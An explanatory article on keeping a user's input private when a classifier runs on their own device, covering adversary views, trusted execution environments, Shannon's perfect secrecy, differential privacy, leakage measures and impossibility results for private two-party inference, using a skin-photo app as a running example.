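# Privacy of user inputs when a machine learning model runs on the user's device: perfect privacy, trusted hardware and leakage

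## Running a classifier on the user's device, and who might see the input

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, and returns a label for it. The company that trains the classifier (the provider) usually runs it on its own servers, so the user's device uploads the input and the server sends back the label. In client-side inference, the trained model runs on the user's device, so the input need not leave it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, lists uses ranging from text processing in a web browser to pedestrian detection in cars.

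*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) puts a provider's model on the user's machine, inside protected hardware, and claims "perfect privacy" for the user's data, meaning that even an adversary with unlimited computing power could learn nothing about it. How much this claim guarantees depends on who the adversary is and what they can observe.

### Training, inference and a skin photo

A model of this kind is a function h(θ, x), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the model's parameters, or weights, which may number in the millions. Training means searching for good values of θ. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the computer picks a labelled example, computes the model's answer, measures how far it is from the correct one, adjusts θ to reduce the gap, and repeats. During inference, which comes after training,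 θ stays fixed and the model computes h(θ, x) for an x that was not in the training data, typically returning a probability for each possible label.

Training a model and using it put different people's data at risk. Much of the research on privacy in machine learning is about whether a finished model reveals whose records it was trained on. The concern here is the new input x and the person it belongs to.

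Sutradhar, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *A Real‐Time Mobile AI‐Assisted System for Skin Disease Prescreening*, built an Android app that shows both stages. They trained a model on a cloud graphics processor, using 30,819 labelled skin images in seven classes, including melanoma, then converted it to a phone format and packaged it in the app. The app works offline. It takes a frame from the camera, resizes it to 640 by 640 pixels, rescales the pixel values, runs the model and displays the predicted class with a confidence score.

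As a running example, suppose a company has trained a skin-photo classifier like this one and wants to sell it per query. The user photographs a mole, pays for one check and gets back a label and a score.

A similar product is already on the market, though it doesn't work offline. SkinVision, a Dutch company, sells a single skin assessment through Apple's App Store for $9.99. According to its listing there, the app may collect health data and user content and link them to the user's identity. SkinVision keeps its users' data on cloud servers. It encrypts the data in transfer and in storage, limits access to authorised staff, and may use anonymised data to improve its AI if the user consents. These are reasonable precautions against outsiders, but the company itself can read the photo, so the user has to trust it to do only what it has promised.

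Developers of other skin apps tell their users less. AJMC's *AI Dermatology Mobile Apps Have Critical Efficacy, Safety Gaps, Review Says* (2024) reports on a *JAMA Dermatology* review of 41 such apps. Sixteen developers stated that they store users' images, twelve stated that they do not, and the other thirteen apparently stated neither. For nineteen apps, the reviewers found no details on how the developer uses the images.

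### Two secrets with two owners

Running the model on the phone appears to give the user the privacy they want, but it also gives them the weights θ. Hanzlik and colleagues name two things that the provider then loses. The first is intellectual property, because good weights take suitable training data and a lot of tuning, and anyone with a copy benefits from that work. (They treat the architecture, the layout of the model's layers, as public and only the weights as secret.) The second is the business model. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries for its image-recognition service at the time, and De Cristofaro puts typical prices for image classification at $1 to $10 per 1,000. A user who holds the weights can classify more photos without paying. Copying the weights takes little skill if the provider has left them unprotected. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that an attacker with physical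 access to a device, or privileged software on it, can copy the whole model from its storage.

Computing h(θ, x) requires both the provider's secret θ and the user's secret x, which each wants to hide from the other. The provider holds both if the computation runs on its server, and the user holds both if it runs in the ordinary way on the phone.

The provider can reasonably ask for model secrecy, which means that the user learns no more about the model than they could by sending it queries and reading the answers. This does not prevent model extraction, which De Cristofaro describes as an attack in which someone sends many queries to a model and builds a near-equivalent copy from the answers. The provider already runs that risk when it sells queries from a server, and model secrecy only means that moving the model to the phone does not add to it.

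Much of the work on protecting on-device models is about the weights θ rather than the input x. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about half of the defence papers they reviewed, and roughly a quarter of the attack papers, address model theft. They classed two of the 17 attack papers under data privacy, one on identifying members of the training set and the other on model inversion. A product that advertises "protected" on-device inference may therefore protect the provider's weights without adding any protection for the photo.

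### Who can observe what

An adversary's view is everything the adversary can observe, including messages, files, timing, memory traffic and power draw. Six adversaries matter for the skin photo. Moving the classifier from the server to the phone changes their views in different ways.

| Adversary | View when the phone uploads the photo | View when the model runs on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The photo, the label and the time of every query | No photo, provided that the app sends none; perhaps billing messages |
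| A network eavesdropper | Encrypted traffic, with its size and timing | Nothing while the phone is offline; otherwise the size and timing of any messages |
| Another app on the phone | Traces in shared hardware while the phone handles the photo | The same, plus traces of the classifier at work |
| A compromised operating system | The photo as it leaves the camera, and the label on the screen | The same, plus whatever the classifier keeps in ordinary memory |
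| Someone with physical access | Memory contents, power draw and radio emissions while the phone handles the photo | The same, for the whole computation |
| The chip maker | Whatever a flaw or a retained key in the phone's chip exposes | The same, plus anything that depends on secrets built into the chip |

Moving the model to the phone improves the first two rows. The other four stay the same or get slightly worse, because the phone now does more work on the photo.

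The entry for the provider is correct only if the program that processes the photo doesn't secretly send any of it out. The provider no longer routinely receives the photo, but it wrote that program. If the program hid a few bits of the image in a billing message, the provider would have a covert channel, a path that a program deliberately uses to send out data it should keep. The claim that the data never leaves the device is therefore a claim about what the program does, and somebody has to check it.

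An operating system normally stops one app from reading another's memory, but apps still share the processor. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack in which one program on an edge device times its own use of a cache (a small, fast memory inside the processor) that it shares with the classifier. From the timings, the attacker recovered the model's architecture and the dimensions of the input image without reading the classifier's memory. The dimensions of a skin photo are fairly harmless, particularly if the app resizes every photo to the same square. Engineers call this kind of leak a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals something about its data.

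A compromised operating system is much worse. In the Android app that Sutradhar and colleagues built, frames pass through the phone's camera software before reaching the model, and the app shows the resulting label on the screen. Whoever controls the operating system can copy the frames and read the label, wherever the classification takes place.

The discussion so far is about keeping the photo private. When the model's weights need protection, the adversary is the user, who owns the phone and can replace its operating system or take it apart.

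### Two meanings of "strong"

Security writers may call an adversary strong because it has more computing power or because it has more access to the machine. An unbounded adversary has unlimited computing power and can break any encryption that relies on a hard mathematical problem. An adversary with more access might run a program on the same processor or attach a probe to the circuit board. A guarantee against one kind of strength does not imply a guarantee against the other.

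The clearest illustration is the one-time tape, which the US Army and Navy used to encipher teletype traffic during the Second World War. Each tape carried a random key as long as the message, and operators used it only once. An eavesdropper who has only the enciphered text cannot work out the message, even with unlimited computing power, because some tape would turn any message of that length into the same text, and all tapes are equally likely.

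NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history from the US signals intelligence agency, describes how the machine that combined the tape with the message leaked the message. A researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope some distance from the machine jumped each time the machine stepped, and found that he could read the plain text from the jumps. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit this in the field, so Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

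The cipher's guarantee covered only an adversary who had nothing but the enciphered text. The engineers had other information too, so they had not broken the cipher. *Physically Observable Cryptography* (Micali and Reyzin, 2004) explains that the proofs of modern cryptography concern abstract computation, whereas a real machine also leaks information through its power consumption and electromagnetic fields. The paper is about ciphers that rest on computationally hard problems, but the one-time tape shows that a cipher secure against unlimited computing power is just as exposed to such leaks.

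Even if a phone's chip withstands every probe, an adversary with unlimited computing power can recover classifier weights that the provider has stored on the phone in an encrypted file. He needs only a copy of the file, since he can try every key until one yields sensible weights. Protected hardware relies on ordinary ciphers for much of what it does, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists attacks on those ciphers among the threats to it, whether they come from new mathematics, more computing power or quantum computers. The consortium, an industry body, adds that engineers can often replace a weakened cipher in software but generally not in hardware.

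### What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area in which a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A program inside a TEE, together with its data, is called an enclave. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as providing "a level of assurance", not certainty, that unauthorised parties cannot read or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Unauthorised parties may include other applications, the operating system, administrators and anyone with physical access to the hardware.

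The basic mechanism is isolation, which *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes for enclaves that share memory chips with the rest of the machine. The processor reads the enclave's data from memory and decrypts it with a key that no other software can obtain. The program computes on the decrypted data inside the processor, which encrypts whatever the program writes back to memory. An operating system that inspects the memory chips sees the enclave's data only in encrypted form.

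Isolation alone is not enough for the provider to trust a stranger's phone with its weights, because the provider could not tell a real enclave from a program that imitates one. Attestation lets it tell them apart. The hardware produces a report that contains the processor's model, its firmware version and a hash of the program (a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes), and signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The provider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. It releases the key that unlocks the weights only if both checks pass. ANSSI insists on both because a genuine chip may be running altered code that leaks everything, and the right code may be running outside any TEE, where the operating system can read its memory.

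The third mechanism, sealing, lets the phone keep the weights between uses without asking the provider for them again. In Intel's version, as Hanzlik and colleagues describe it, the processor derives a key from the enclave's identity and a root key in the hardware. Only the same enclave on the same machine can derive that key again. The phone can then keep the weights in ordinary storage as an encrypted file, and the classifier works offline.

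Sealing does not show whether a file is the latest one. If the enclave seals a counter with ten paid checks left on it, the user can copy the sealed file, use up the ten checks and put the copy back. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, known as rollback, and point to hardware counters and distributed software as remedies.

TEEs come in several designs. Intel SGX divides an application into an ordinary part and an enclave, which exchange data only through predefined channels. Arm TrustZone divides the whole system into a Secure World and a Non-Secure World. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) uses this division to run models on small devices. ANSSI notes that TrustZone does not itself provide remote attestation. Confidential virtual machines, such as those based on AMD SEV, Intel TDX or Arm CCA, protect an entire operating system and its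 applications, and each machine has its own encryption key. Manufacturers now reserve them for servers.

Sources disagree about how far a TEE protects against people with physical access to the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium says a TEE should address basic physical attacks, such as monitoring the wires between processor and memory, and excludes only sophisticated ones, such as probing the chip with an electron microscope. ANSSI, writing about server hardware, notes that vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, along with attacks by the manufacturer or its supply chain. It also concludes that the technology cannot stop a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. A phone's owner is in much the same position as that administrator, and also has physical access to the device. This matters mainly for the provider, whose weights the enclave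 is supposed to hide from the owner.

The enclave may not be meant to protect the photo. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a TEE to help run models on user devices, with a malicious user as the adversary. The paper explicitly does not address input privacy, on the grounds that the input belongs to the device's owner and the inference involves nobody else. The input starts in ordinary memory, where the app converts it to numbers before it enters the TEE. The operating system could therefore take the photo before the enclave received anything.

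## What perfect privacy means, and what it does not

Perfect privacy is a claim about one adversary's view. Let X be the user's input, here a photo, and V the adversary's view, with x and v as particular values. Before seeing anything, the adversary has some idea of how likely each photo is, which is his prior, P(x). After seeing v, he revises it to the posterior, P(x | v). He has unlimited computing power and knows the whole design, but not the random numbers the device draws while it works.

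### Three definitions that agree

The condition can take three forms:

- Equal views: for any two inputs x and x′ and every view v, P(v | x) = P(v | x′). A photo of a melanoma and a photo of a freckle produce each possible view with the same probability.
- Posterior equal to prior: P(x | v) = P(x) for every prior, every input and every view that can occur. The adversary ends up believing what he believed at the start.
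- Zero mutual information: I(X;V) = 0 for every prior. Mutual information is the average of log₂ [P(x | v) / P(x)] over inputs and views. It measures, in bits, how much the view reduces the adversary's uncertainty about the input.

Bayes' rule, P(x | v) = P(x) · P(v | x) / P(v), shows that equal views imply an unchanged posterior, and vice versa. Here P(v) is the average of P(v | x) over all inputs, weighted by the prior. If P(v | x) is the same for every input, it equals that average, so P(v | x) / P(v) is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, for any two inputs x and x′, there is a prior that gives both a positive probability. If the posterior equals that prior, then P(v | x) and P(v | x′) must both equal P(v), and therefore each other. Reyzin writes out both steps for encryption in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*.

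If the posterior always equals the prior, mutual information is zero, because every logarithm in the average is log 1. The converse also holds, because positive and negative terms cannot cancel to give a zero average when the view reveals something. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2012), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, show this with a standard result, Pinsker's inequality. By this inequality, mutual information is at least twice the square of the distance between the real joint distribution of X and V and the one they would have if they were independent. If mutual information is zero, the distance is zero, so the view is independent of the input.

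The phrase "for every prior" matters little when the mutual information is exactly zero, because checking a single prior that gives every input some chance would then be enough, but it matters a great deal when a designer settles for "nearly zero". Bellare and colleagues describe a line on which an eavesdropper receives two messages intact, all zeros and all ones, and the rest garbled. The average leak is negligible when messages are random, because those two almost never come up, but the eavesdropper reads every message if the sender uses only those two, say to cast a yes-or-no vote. Research on such lines had long assumed random messages, although Bellare and colleagues point out that the original definition of perfect secrecy did not.

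### Shannon's perfect secrecy, on one pixel

That definition dates from Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, most of which came from a confidential report he had written in 1946. Shannon asked what an enemy with unlimited time and manpower could learn from an intercepted message. He defined perfect secrecy to mean that the enemy's probabilities for the possible messages are the same after the interception as before, whatever those probabilities were, and proved that this is equivalent to equal views. He also assumed that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key, because the enemy will eventually find out how it works.

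The one-time pad, the mathematical form of the wartime one-time tape, meets this definition, as an example with one grey pixel shows. The pixel's brightness x is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The device draws a key k from the same 256 numbers, each equally likely, and sends v = x + k, subtracting 256 if the sum exceeds 255. If x = 200 and k = 100, the sum is 300, so the device sends 44.

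Suppose the adversary sees 44. The pixel could have been 200 with a key of 100, or 10 with a key of 34. Every brightness has exactly one key that turns it into 44, and the device draws that key with probability 1/256. So P(44 | x) = 1/256 for all 256 values of x, and the same holds for every other v. An adversary who was 70% sure that the pixel was dark before seeing 44 is still 70% sure afterwards.

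The proof applies only when the key is used once. If the device adds the same k to two pixels, the adversary can subtract one result from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference in brightness between the two pixels. If the device reused k across a whole photo, these differences would show the outline of the mole.

Perfect privacy requires many fresh keys, and Shannon proved that no scheme can avoid this. Suppose a scrambled value of 44 can occur. If no key could turn some brightness into 44, an adversary who saw 44 could rule that brightness out. Each of the 256 brightnesses therefore needs a key that turns it into 44. No two brightnesses can share that key, because the receiver could not tell which one was sent. A perfect scheme therefore needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. A colour photo of 640 by 640 pixels, the size that the skin app of Sutradhar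 and colleagues uses, takes up about 1.2 megabytes at one byte per colour, so perfectly hiding an arbitrary photo of that size takes 1.2 megabytes of key that must never be reused. Shannon thought such systems suitable for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where there are few possible messages, such as "yes" and "no", which need only one random bit.

Shannon's bound on key length applies when a recipient has to recover the message. In client-side inference, the provider isn't supposed to recover the user's input, so a design can achieve perfect privacy against the provider without a key by showing it nothing.

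### Statistical and computational privacy

Even a very rare fault breaks perfect privacy. Suppose that once in a trillion runs, the phone's random number generator fails and returns k = 0. The phone then sends the pixel unscrambled, so the views for two different pixels no longer have identical distributions. The difference is too small to matter in practice, and statistical privacy allows for it. Under the definition for ciphers in *Private-Key Encryption* (Vadhan and Rosen, 2006), the adversary may apply any yes-or-no test to what he sees. For any two inputs, the probabilities of a "yes" may differ by at most ε, which is one in a trillion in this example.

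A guessing game shows what ε means in practice. The adversary picks two photos, and the device flips a fair coin to choose which one to process. The adversary then looks at the view and guesses which photo it was. He is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε/2. Bellare and colleagues prove that ε also limits how much the view improves his chance of working out any property of the input, such as whether it shows a melanoma. The errors can add up over many photos, so ε has to be very small.

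Allowing a small error barely reduces the number of keys needed. According to Vadhan and Rosen, a cipher with error ε still needs at least (1 − ε) times as many keys as there are messages. Even with an error of 1%, which is far too large for most purposes, encrypting the pixel requires 254 keys instead of 256.

Computational privacy saves much more. It only has to withstand tests that somebody could actually run, so the views for two inputs may be completely different as long as no such test can tell them apart. For example, suppose a 1.2-megabyte photo is encrypted in the ordinary way with a 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ keys and about 2⁹'⁸³⁰'⁴⁰⁰ possible photos of that size, so the ciphertext rules out nearly all the photos. An adversary with unlimited computing power can find the right one by trying every key, as with an encrypted file of weights.

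Shannon worked through the same attack on a toy cipher that shifts every letter of an English text by the same number of places. An enemy who intercepts one letter learns nothing about the original letter, so the cipher is perfect for a single letter. In his example, four intercepted letters leave two of the 26 shifts plausible, and five leave only the right one.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, provides computational privacy. In the skin example, the phone would encrypt the photo and upload it, the provider would run its classifier on the ciphertext, and the phone would decrypt the resulting label. Deng, Ramkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Private Inference in Quantized Models*, class homomorphic encryption with the cryptographic approaches, whose drawbacks include heavy computation and sometimes a less accurate model. They contrast these with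 information-theoretic methods, which protect privacy even against adversaries with unlimited computing power. In a homomorphic scheme, the provider receives an encrypted copy of the whole photo. The phone reuses one short key for many photos, so by Shannon's bound the secrecy cannot be perfect, and it depends on a mathematical problem remaining hard to solve.

A guarantee can also hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power without being perfect. In Deng and colleagues' scheme, the user's device combines the input's numbers into several sums and sends those to the server. The server learns these sums exactly but can't learn anything more about the input, however much computing it does. The paper measures the user's loss of privacy by the number of sums sent. "Information-theoretic privacy" on a product page could mean something like this, so it matters how much information the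 server still receives.

### Noise, differential privacy and bounds on leakage

The one-time pad is an extreme case of adding random noise to an input. Suppose the device adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the pixel. An adversary who sees 44 knows that the pixel was between 34 and 54. The pad hides everything because its noise covers the whole range evenly and wraps around at the end. The classifier would get nothing useful from such a pixel unless something removed the noise, and blinding, the subject of a later section, depends on removing it. Noise that stays in has to be weak enough for the classifier to work, so an adversary can still learn something about the input.

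Differential privacy precisely measures the strength of the noise and is usually used to protect training data. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) describes how differentially private algorithms add noise during training. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) uses a related measure to protect the training set from the person who sends the queries. Neither guarantee hides a user's photo from the provider.

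Local differential privacy is the version of differential privacy for a single person's data. Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, state the condition as P(V in S | x) ≤ e^ε · P(V in S | x′) + δ, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of views. This is perfect privacy when ε and δ are both zero, and statistical privacy with error δ when only ε is zero. Local differential privacy differs from both by allowing a nonzero ε, which here limits a ratio between probabilities and which designers rarely set near zero.

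To see what a given ε permits, suppose a phone reports whether a classifier found a melanoma, but gives the wrong answer at random just often enough to satisfy the condition with δ = 0. Suppose also the classifier labels 1% of photos positive. The table shows the probability the adversary assigns to a positive label after the phone reports "positive".

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Probability that the label really was positive |
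|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | 99.999% |

Values like those in the bottom row occur in practice. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of Apple's use of local differential privacy that found a small ε for each piece of data but a total as high as 16 per day. The total grows because the ε values of separate reports on the same input add up, as Tian and Tandon prove for their own version. Ten reports on one photo at ε = 1 each guarantee no more privacy than one report at ε = 10.

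Tian and Tandon relax the condition further by applying it only to pairs of inputs within a chosen distance of each other. This allows less noise, but the guarantee weakens for photos that are further apart, as a photo of a melanoma and one of clear skin may well be. In their experiments, stronger privacy often made the model less useful.

Other designs limit the mutual information, or the accuracy with which an attacker could reconstruct the input. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), for example, passes the input through an encoder that discards information. It proves that nobody can invert the encoder, then uses mutual information to assess whether an attacker who has the encoder could still reconstruct the input with high probability.

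Preventing anyone from reconstructing the input is a reasonable goal, but it is not perfect privacy. A classifier discards nearly everything in a photo. Countless photos lead to the label "melanoma", so nobody could reconstruct the user's photo from the label alone, yet the label is what the user most wanted to hide. For this reason, Bellare and colleagues insist that encryption hide every property of a message, not only the message as a whole.

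A small limit on mutual information can also allow more leakage than it seems to. Bellare and colleagues prove an inequality under which a limit of 0.01 bits, even for every prior, still allows a statistical error of up to 0.14. An error of 0.14 would let the adversary in the guessing game be right 57% of the time. Wang and Tay (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Information-Theoretic Privacy Metrics And Probabilistic Information Privacy*, complain that averages like mutual information have no clear meaning for privacy. They start from a stricter condition, which limits the ratio of posterior to prior for every input and practically every outcome.

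### When the phone reports the label

Now suppose that the photo stays on the phone but the app sends the label to the provider, perhaps for statistics. The provider's view then depends on the input, so this isn't perfect privacy. How serious the leak is depends on how we measure leakage.

If the classifier has ten classes, a natural limit is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is the most the label can carry on average. A photo contains millions of bits. The limit is also the label's maximal leakage, which measures how much seeing the label improves an adversary's chance of guessing whatever they most want to know about the input. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) shows that limiting maximal leakage is a stricter requirement than limiting mutual information.

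A yes-or-no label with a 1% chance of "yes" carries only 0.08 bits on average, but a "yes" leaks far more than a "no". Saeidian and colleagues measure the leak from each outcome separately. If the classifier always gives the same photo the same label, a label with probability p leaks log₂ (1/p) bits. A negative result has probability 0.99 and leaks 0.014 bits. A positive result leaks 6.64 bits, about 80 times the average and twice the limit for the ten-class label. It raises the adversary's belief that the app found a melanoma from 1% to 100%, a factor of 100, and log₂ 100 is 6.64. The average is low because 99 in 100 users get a negative result, but that does not protect the user who gets a positive one.

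Maximal leakage has the same weakness, since it too averages over outcomes. Saeidian and colleagues give an example with three equally likely secrets and two systems, each with a maximal leakage of exactly one bit. In the first system, one secret has probability two thirds after any outcome. In the second, one outcome reveals the secret completely and occurs one time in six. They note that an average may not be good enough where requirements are strict, as in healthcare.

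If the app also reports its confidence score, it leaks more. Tian and Tandon cite work in which an attacker reconstructed inputs from a model's outputs. An adversary with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could compute the score of every possible photo and keep those that match the reported score.

A designer who needs to send the label to the provider can still make an exact promise by requiring the provider's views to be equal only for inputs with the same label. The provider then learns the label and nothing else about the input, which is a respectable guarantee but not perfect privacy.

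### When only the fact and time of a query are visible

Suppose the skin app in the running example, which charges per check, sends the provider the same message, "one check used", after each photo. If the timing of the message doesn't depend on the photo either, the provider's view is the same for any two photos and the definition holds. The provider still learns that this user was worried about a mole on Tuesday night.

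Shannon addressed this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that a purist might object that the enemy at least knows somebody sent a message. He proposed counting "no message" as one of the possible messages, and enciphering and sending a blank when there is nothing to say. For the app, this means X can also take the value "no photo today". The billing message then breaks perfect privacy, because it appears for every photo and never for "no photo". The app could fix this by sending one message every night regardless of use, but the provider could no longer use those messages to bill per check.

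Timing can also reveal the contents of an earlier query. Suppose that 80% of users who get a positive result check again within a day, and 10% of other users do. When the provider sees a second billing message the next morning, its estimate of the probability that the first result was positive rises from 1% to about 7.5%. Each message was harmless on its own, but the estimate rises because the user's decision to check again depended on the first result.

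*ON-OFF Privacy Against Correlation Over Time* (Ye, Naim and El Rouayheb, 2021) studies a user who fetches videos from a server and wants privacy only some of the time. People tend to stay with the same channel, so a request made without privacy shows the server what the user was probably watching in private just before. The paper therefore requires the mutual information between the private requests and everything the server has received so far to be zero, and it assumes that the server has unlimited memory and computing power. To hide a request completely from a single server, the user has to download the latest item from every channel.

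### When the phone sends nothing

If the app works offline and never sends anything, the provider's view is blank for every photo x. P(blank | x) = 1 for all x, so the posterior equals the prior and the mutual information is zero. All three definitions hold, and the proof requires no cryptography, special hardware or assumptions about the model. The plain Android app that Sutradhar and colleagues built meets the definition against its developer, as long as it sends nothing.

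The same app does not have perfect privacy against a compromised operating system, because the operating system's view includes the camera frames. Even if the photo reached an enclave without being exposed to the operating system, that view would still include the enclave's encrypted memory, so privacy would be computational at best. The privacy guarantee differs across these cases because the view V differs, while the photo and the model stay the same.

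The definition therefore covers only the information included in V. If V leaves out the timing of messages, a crash report or next month's backup, the photo may still leak even though the proof is correct.

Checking each item on the list separately isn't enough either. In the one-pixel example, the scrambled value (44) and the key (100) are each perfectly private alone, because each has the same distribution whatever the pixel is. But an adversary who finds the scrambled value in a network log and the key in a backup can recover the pixel by computing 44 − 100 + 256 = 200.

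## Why perfect input privacy and a secret model need hardware or several servers

An offline app gives the user perfect privacy against the provider, but the user then holds the weights. The provider can instead keep the weights on its server and let the phone and the server exchange messages until the phone has its label. Cryptographers have designed many protocols for this, but none can give the user perfect privacy and also keep the model secret from a user with unlimited computing power.

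### One paid answer gives away all the others

Suppose the phone holds the input x and the server holds the model θ. Each side draws random numbers, its coins. Both run publicly known programs, and the messages they exchange form a transcript t. At the end, the phone computes the model's answer, h(θ, x), from x, its coins and t. Assume this answer is always correct and the server's view has the same distribution for every input.

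The user has paid for the answer on x and now wants the answer on another input, x′, for nothing:

1. The server's view has the same distribution for x and x′. The transcript t came up with x, so it could also have come up with x′, with the same model and the same server coins.
2. Some set of coins would therefore have made a phone holding x′ send exactly the messages in t. The user looks for it by trying every possible set. To test one, the user runs the phone's program on x′ with those coins, feeds it the server's messages from t, and checks that the program's own messages match t. The test doesn't require knowing θ.
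3. The server reacts only to the messages it receives. If the phone had held x′ and the coins that passed the test, the conversation with this server would have been t, word for word.
4. The protocol always gives the right answer, so the user finishes the phone's program with x′, those coins and t. The output is h(θ, x′).

The user can repeat this for every possible input and build a table of all the model's answers. The table may not reveal the weights, but it can replace the model. Model secrecy should let the user learn only what they can work out from the answers to their queries, but here the user paid for one query and learned the answers to every possible query. The provider can't detect this, because the user followed the protocol and did the search offline afterwards.

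### The argument on a one-bit input

A toy skin classifier takes a single bit as input, 0 for a pale mole and 1 for a dark one. The model consists of two answers, a₀ for input 0 and a₁ for input 1, where an answer of 0 means "benign" and 1 means "suspicious". Suppose a₀ = 0 and a₁ = 1.

The protocol works with remainders after division by 33. Every number from 0 to 32 is the cube of exactly one number in that range. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate a number's cube root directly. In this example, only the server knows the factors.

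The user has a pale mole, so x = 0. The phone draws a random number, 7, and cubes it to get 343, which leaves 13. It then draws another random number, 26, and sends the pair (13, 26). For a dark mole, it would have sent (26, 13).

The server takes the cube roots of both numbers and gets 7 and 5. It flips each answer whose matching root is odd. Both roots are odd, so it flips both answers and sends back 1 and 0. The phone has the first root, 7, so it flips the 1 back to 0 and displays "benign".

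Cubing only shuffles the numbers from 0 to 32, so each of the 1,089 possible pairs is equally likely for either kind of mole, and the user has perfect privacy. To read the second answer, the user needs the cube root of 26. Trying the numbers in turn gives 5, since 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. That root is odd, so the second answer is 1, "suspicious". As in the general argument, a phone with a dark mole would have sent the same pair if it had drawn 5, and 13 as the other number.

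If the server uses a number several hundred digits long instead of 33, no ordinary computer could finish the search in a reasonable time, as far as anyone knows. The user still has perfect privacy, and the answer the user didn't pay for now has computational secrecy. This simple version assumes both sides follow the protocol, because a user who sends two cubes can read both answers.

### The published theorem

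Cryptographers call the toy task oblivious transfer. *The All-or-Nothing Nature of Two-Party Secure Computation* (Beimel, Malkin and Micali, 1999) uses it as one example for a general theorem about two parties with unlimited computing power. In the theorem's setting, one party learns the result and nothing else about the other's secret, and the other party learns nothing.

In terms of classifiers, the theorem says that no protocol can achieve this if two of the models the provider might hold agree on one input and disagree on another. Any useful range of classifiers contains such a pair. For example, models A and B might both call a certain freckle benign but disagree about a certain mole. The proof compares the transcripts:

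- Under model A, the mole and the freckle must produce the same distribution of transcripts, because the provider must not learn which photo it was.
- On the freckle, models A and B must produce the same distribution, because their answers agree and the user must learn nothing else about the model.
- Under model B, the freckle and the mole must again produce the same distribution.

Models A and B therefore produce the same transcripts on the mole even though their answers differ, so the user can't tell which answer is right. Beimel and colleagues use a further step from earlier work by Chor and Kushilevitz to show that the phone's own random choices don't help.

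If no such pair of models exists, one answer determines all the others, so the provider can send that answer. Extra rounds and randomness never help, because either a single message is enough or no protocol works, even when both sides follow the rules.

The proof assumes exact privacy and answers that are always right. *Characterizing Optimal Security and Round-Complexity for Secure OR Evaluation* (Jhanji, Maji and Meyer, 2017) describes accuracy and privacy as inherently at odds for most interesting functions. It studies the trade-off in the simplest hard case, in which two people want to know whether at least one of their secret bits is 1.

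None of this stops a provider from hiding its model from users with realistic computing power. Beimel and colleagues note that two parties with limited computing power can securely compute every function if factoring large numbers is hard. Their main result is that if two such parties can securely compute even one of the functions that the theorem rules out for unlimited power, they can securely compute every function. A provider that accepts computational secrecy for its model may therefore be able to offer the user perfect privacy, as in the toy protocol.

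### Looking up one entry in a database

*Private Information Retrieval* (Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, 1998) proves a similar limit for a simpler problem, in which a user wants one bit from a server's database without revealing its position. If the database has a million bits and privacy isn't required, the user can send the position and get the bit back with about 21 bits of communication. With perfect privacy and one server, it takes a million bits, as many as downloading the whole database.

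The proof is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ possible databases, so if there were fewer than 2ⁿ possible conversations about position i, two different databases would share a conversation. These databases differ at some position j, and privacy requires that the same conversation also be possible on both when the user wants position j. The user would then output the same bit for both databases and be wrong about one of them. So there must be at least 2ⁿ possible conversations, and the two sides need at least n bits to tell them apart.

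A classifier resembles a database with one entry for every possible photo, and its weights are a compressed version of that database. Putting the whole model on the phone corresponds to downloading the whole database. The analogy is limited because the proof allows for every possible database, whereas a network of a given size can produce only some of the possible tables of answers, so the bound doesn't determine how large the download must be. The provider of a classifier, unlike the database owner, also objects to the user reading everything.

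This limit also disappears if the user settles for computational privacy. Chor and colleagues cite a single-server scheme by Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky whose communication grows much more slowly than the database, if a certain problem in number theory is hard. *One-Way Functions Are Essential for Single-Server Private Information Retrieval* shows that a single-server scheme needs some such assumption if the server sends fewer than n bits.

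### Splitting the input between servers

Perfect privacy takes far fewer resources with two servers that hold the same database and don't share the requests they receive. Suppose the database has four bits and the user wants the third. The phone picks a random set of positions, say 1 and 3, and sends it to the first server. It sends the second server the same set with position 3 removed if present or added if absent. In this case, that leaves only position 1. Each server adds up the bits at the positions in its set and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The two replies differ exactly when the third bit is 1. Each server receives a completely random set, whichever bit the user wants.

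In this form, the user sends each server n bits to describe the set, which saves nothing over downloading the whole database. Chor and colleagues arrange the database as a square, which reduces the total to 4√n bits, or 4,000 for a database of a million bits. The communication in their best two-server scheme grows only with the cube root of n.

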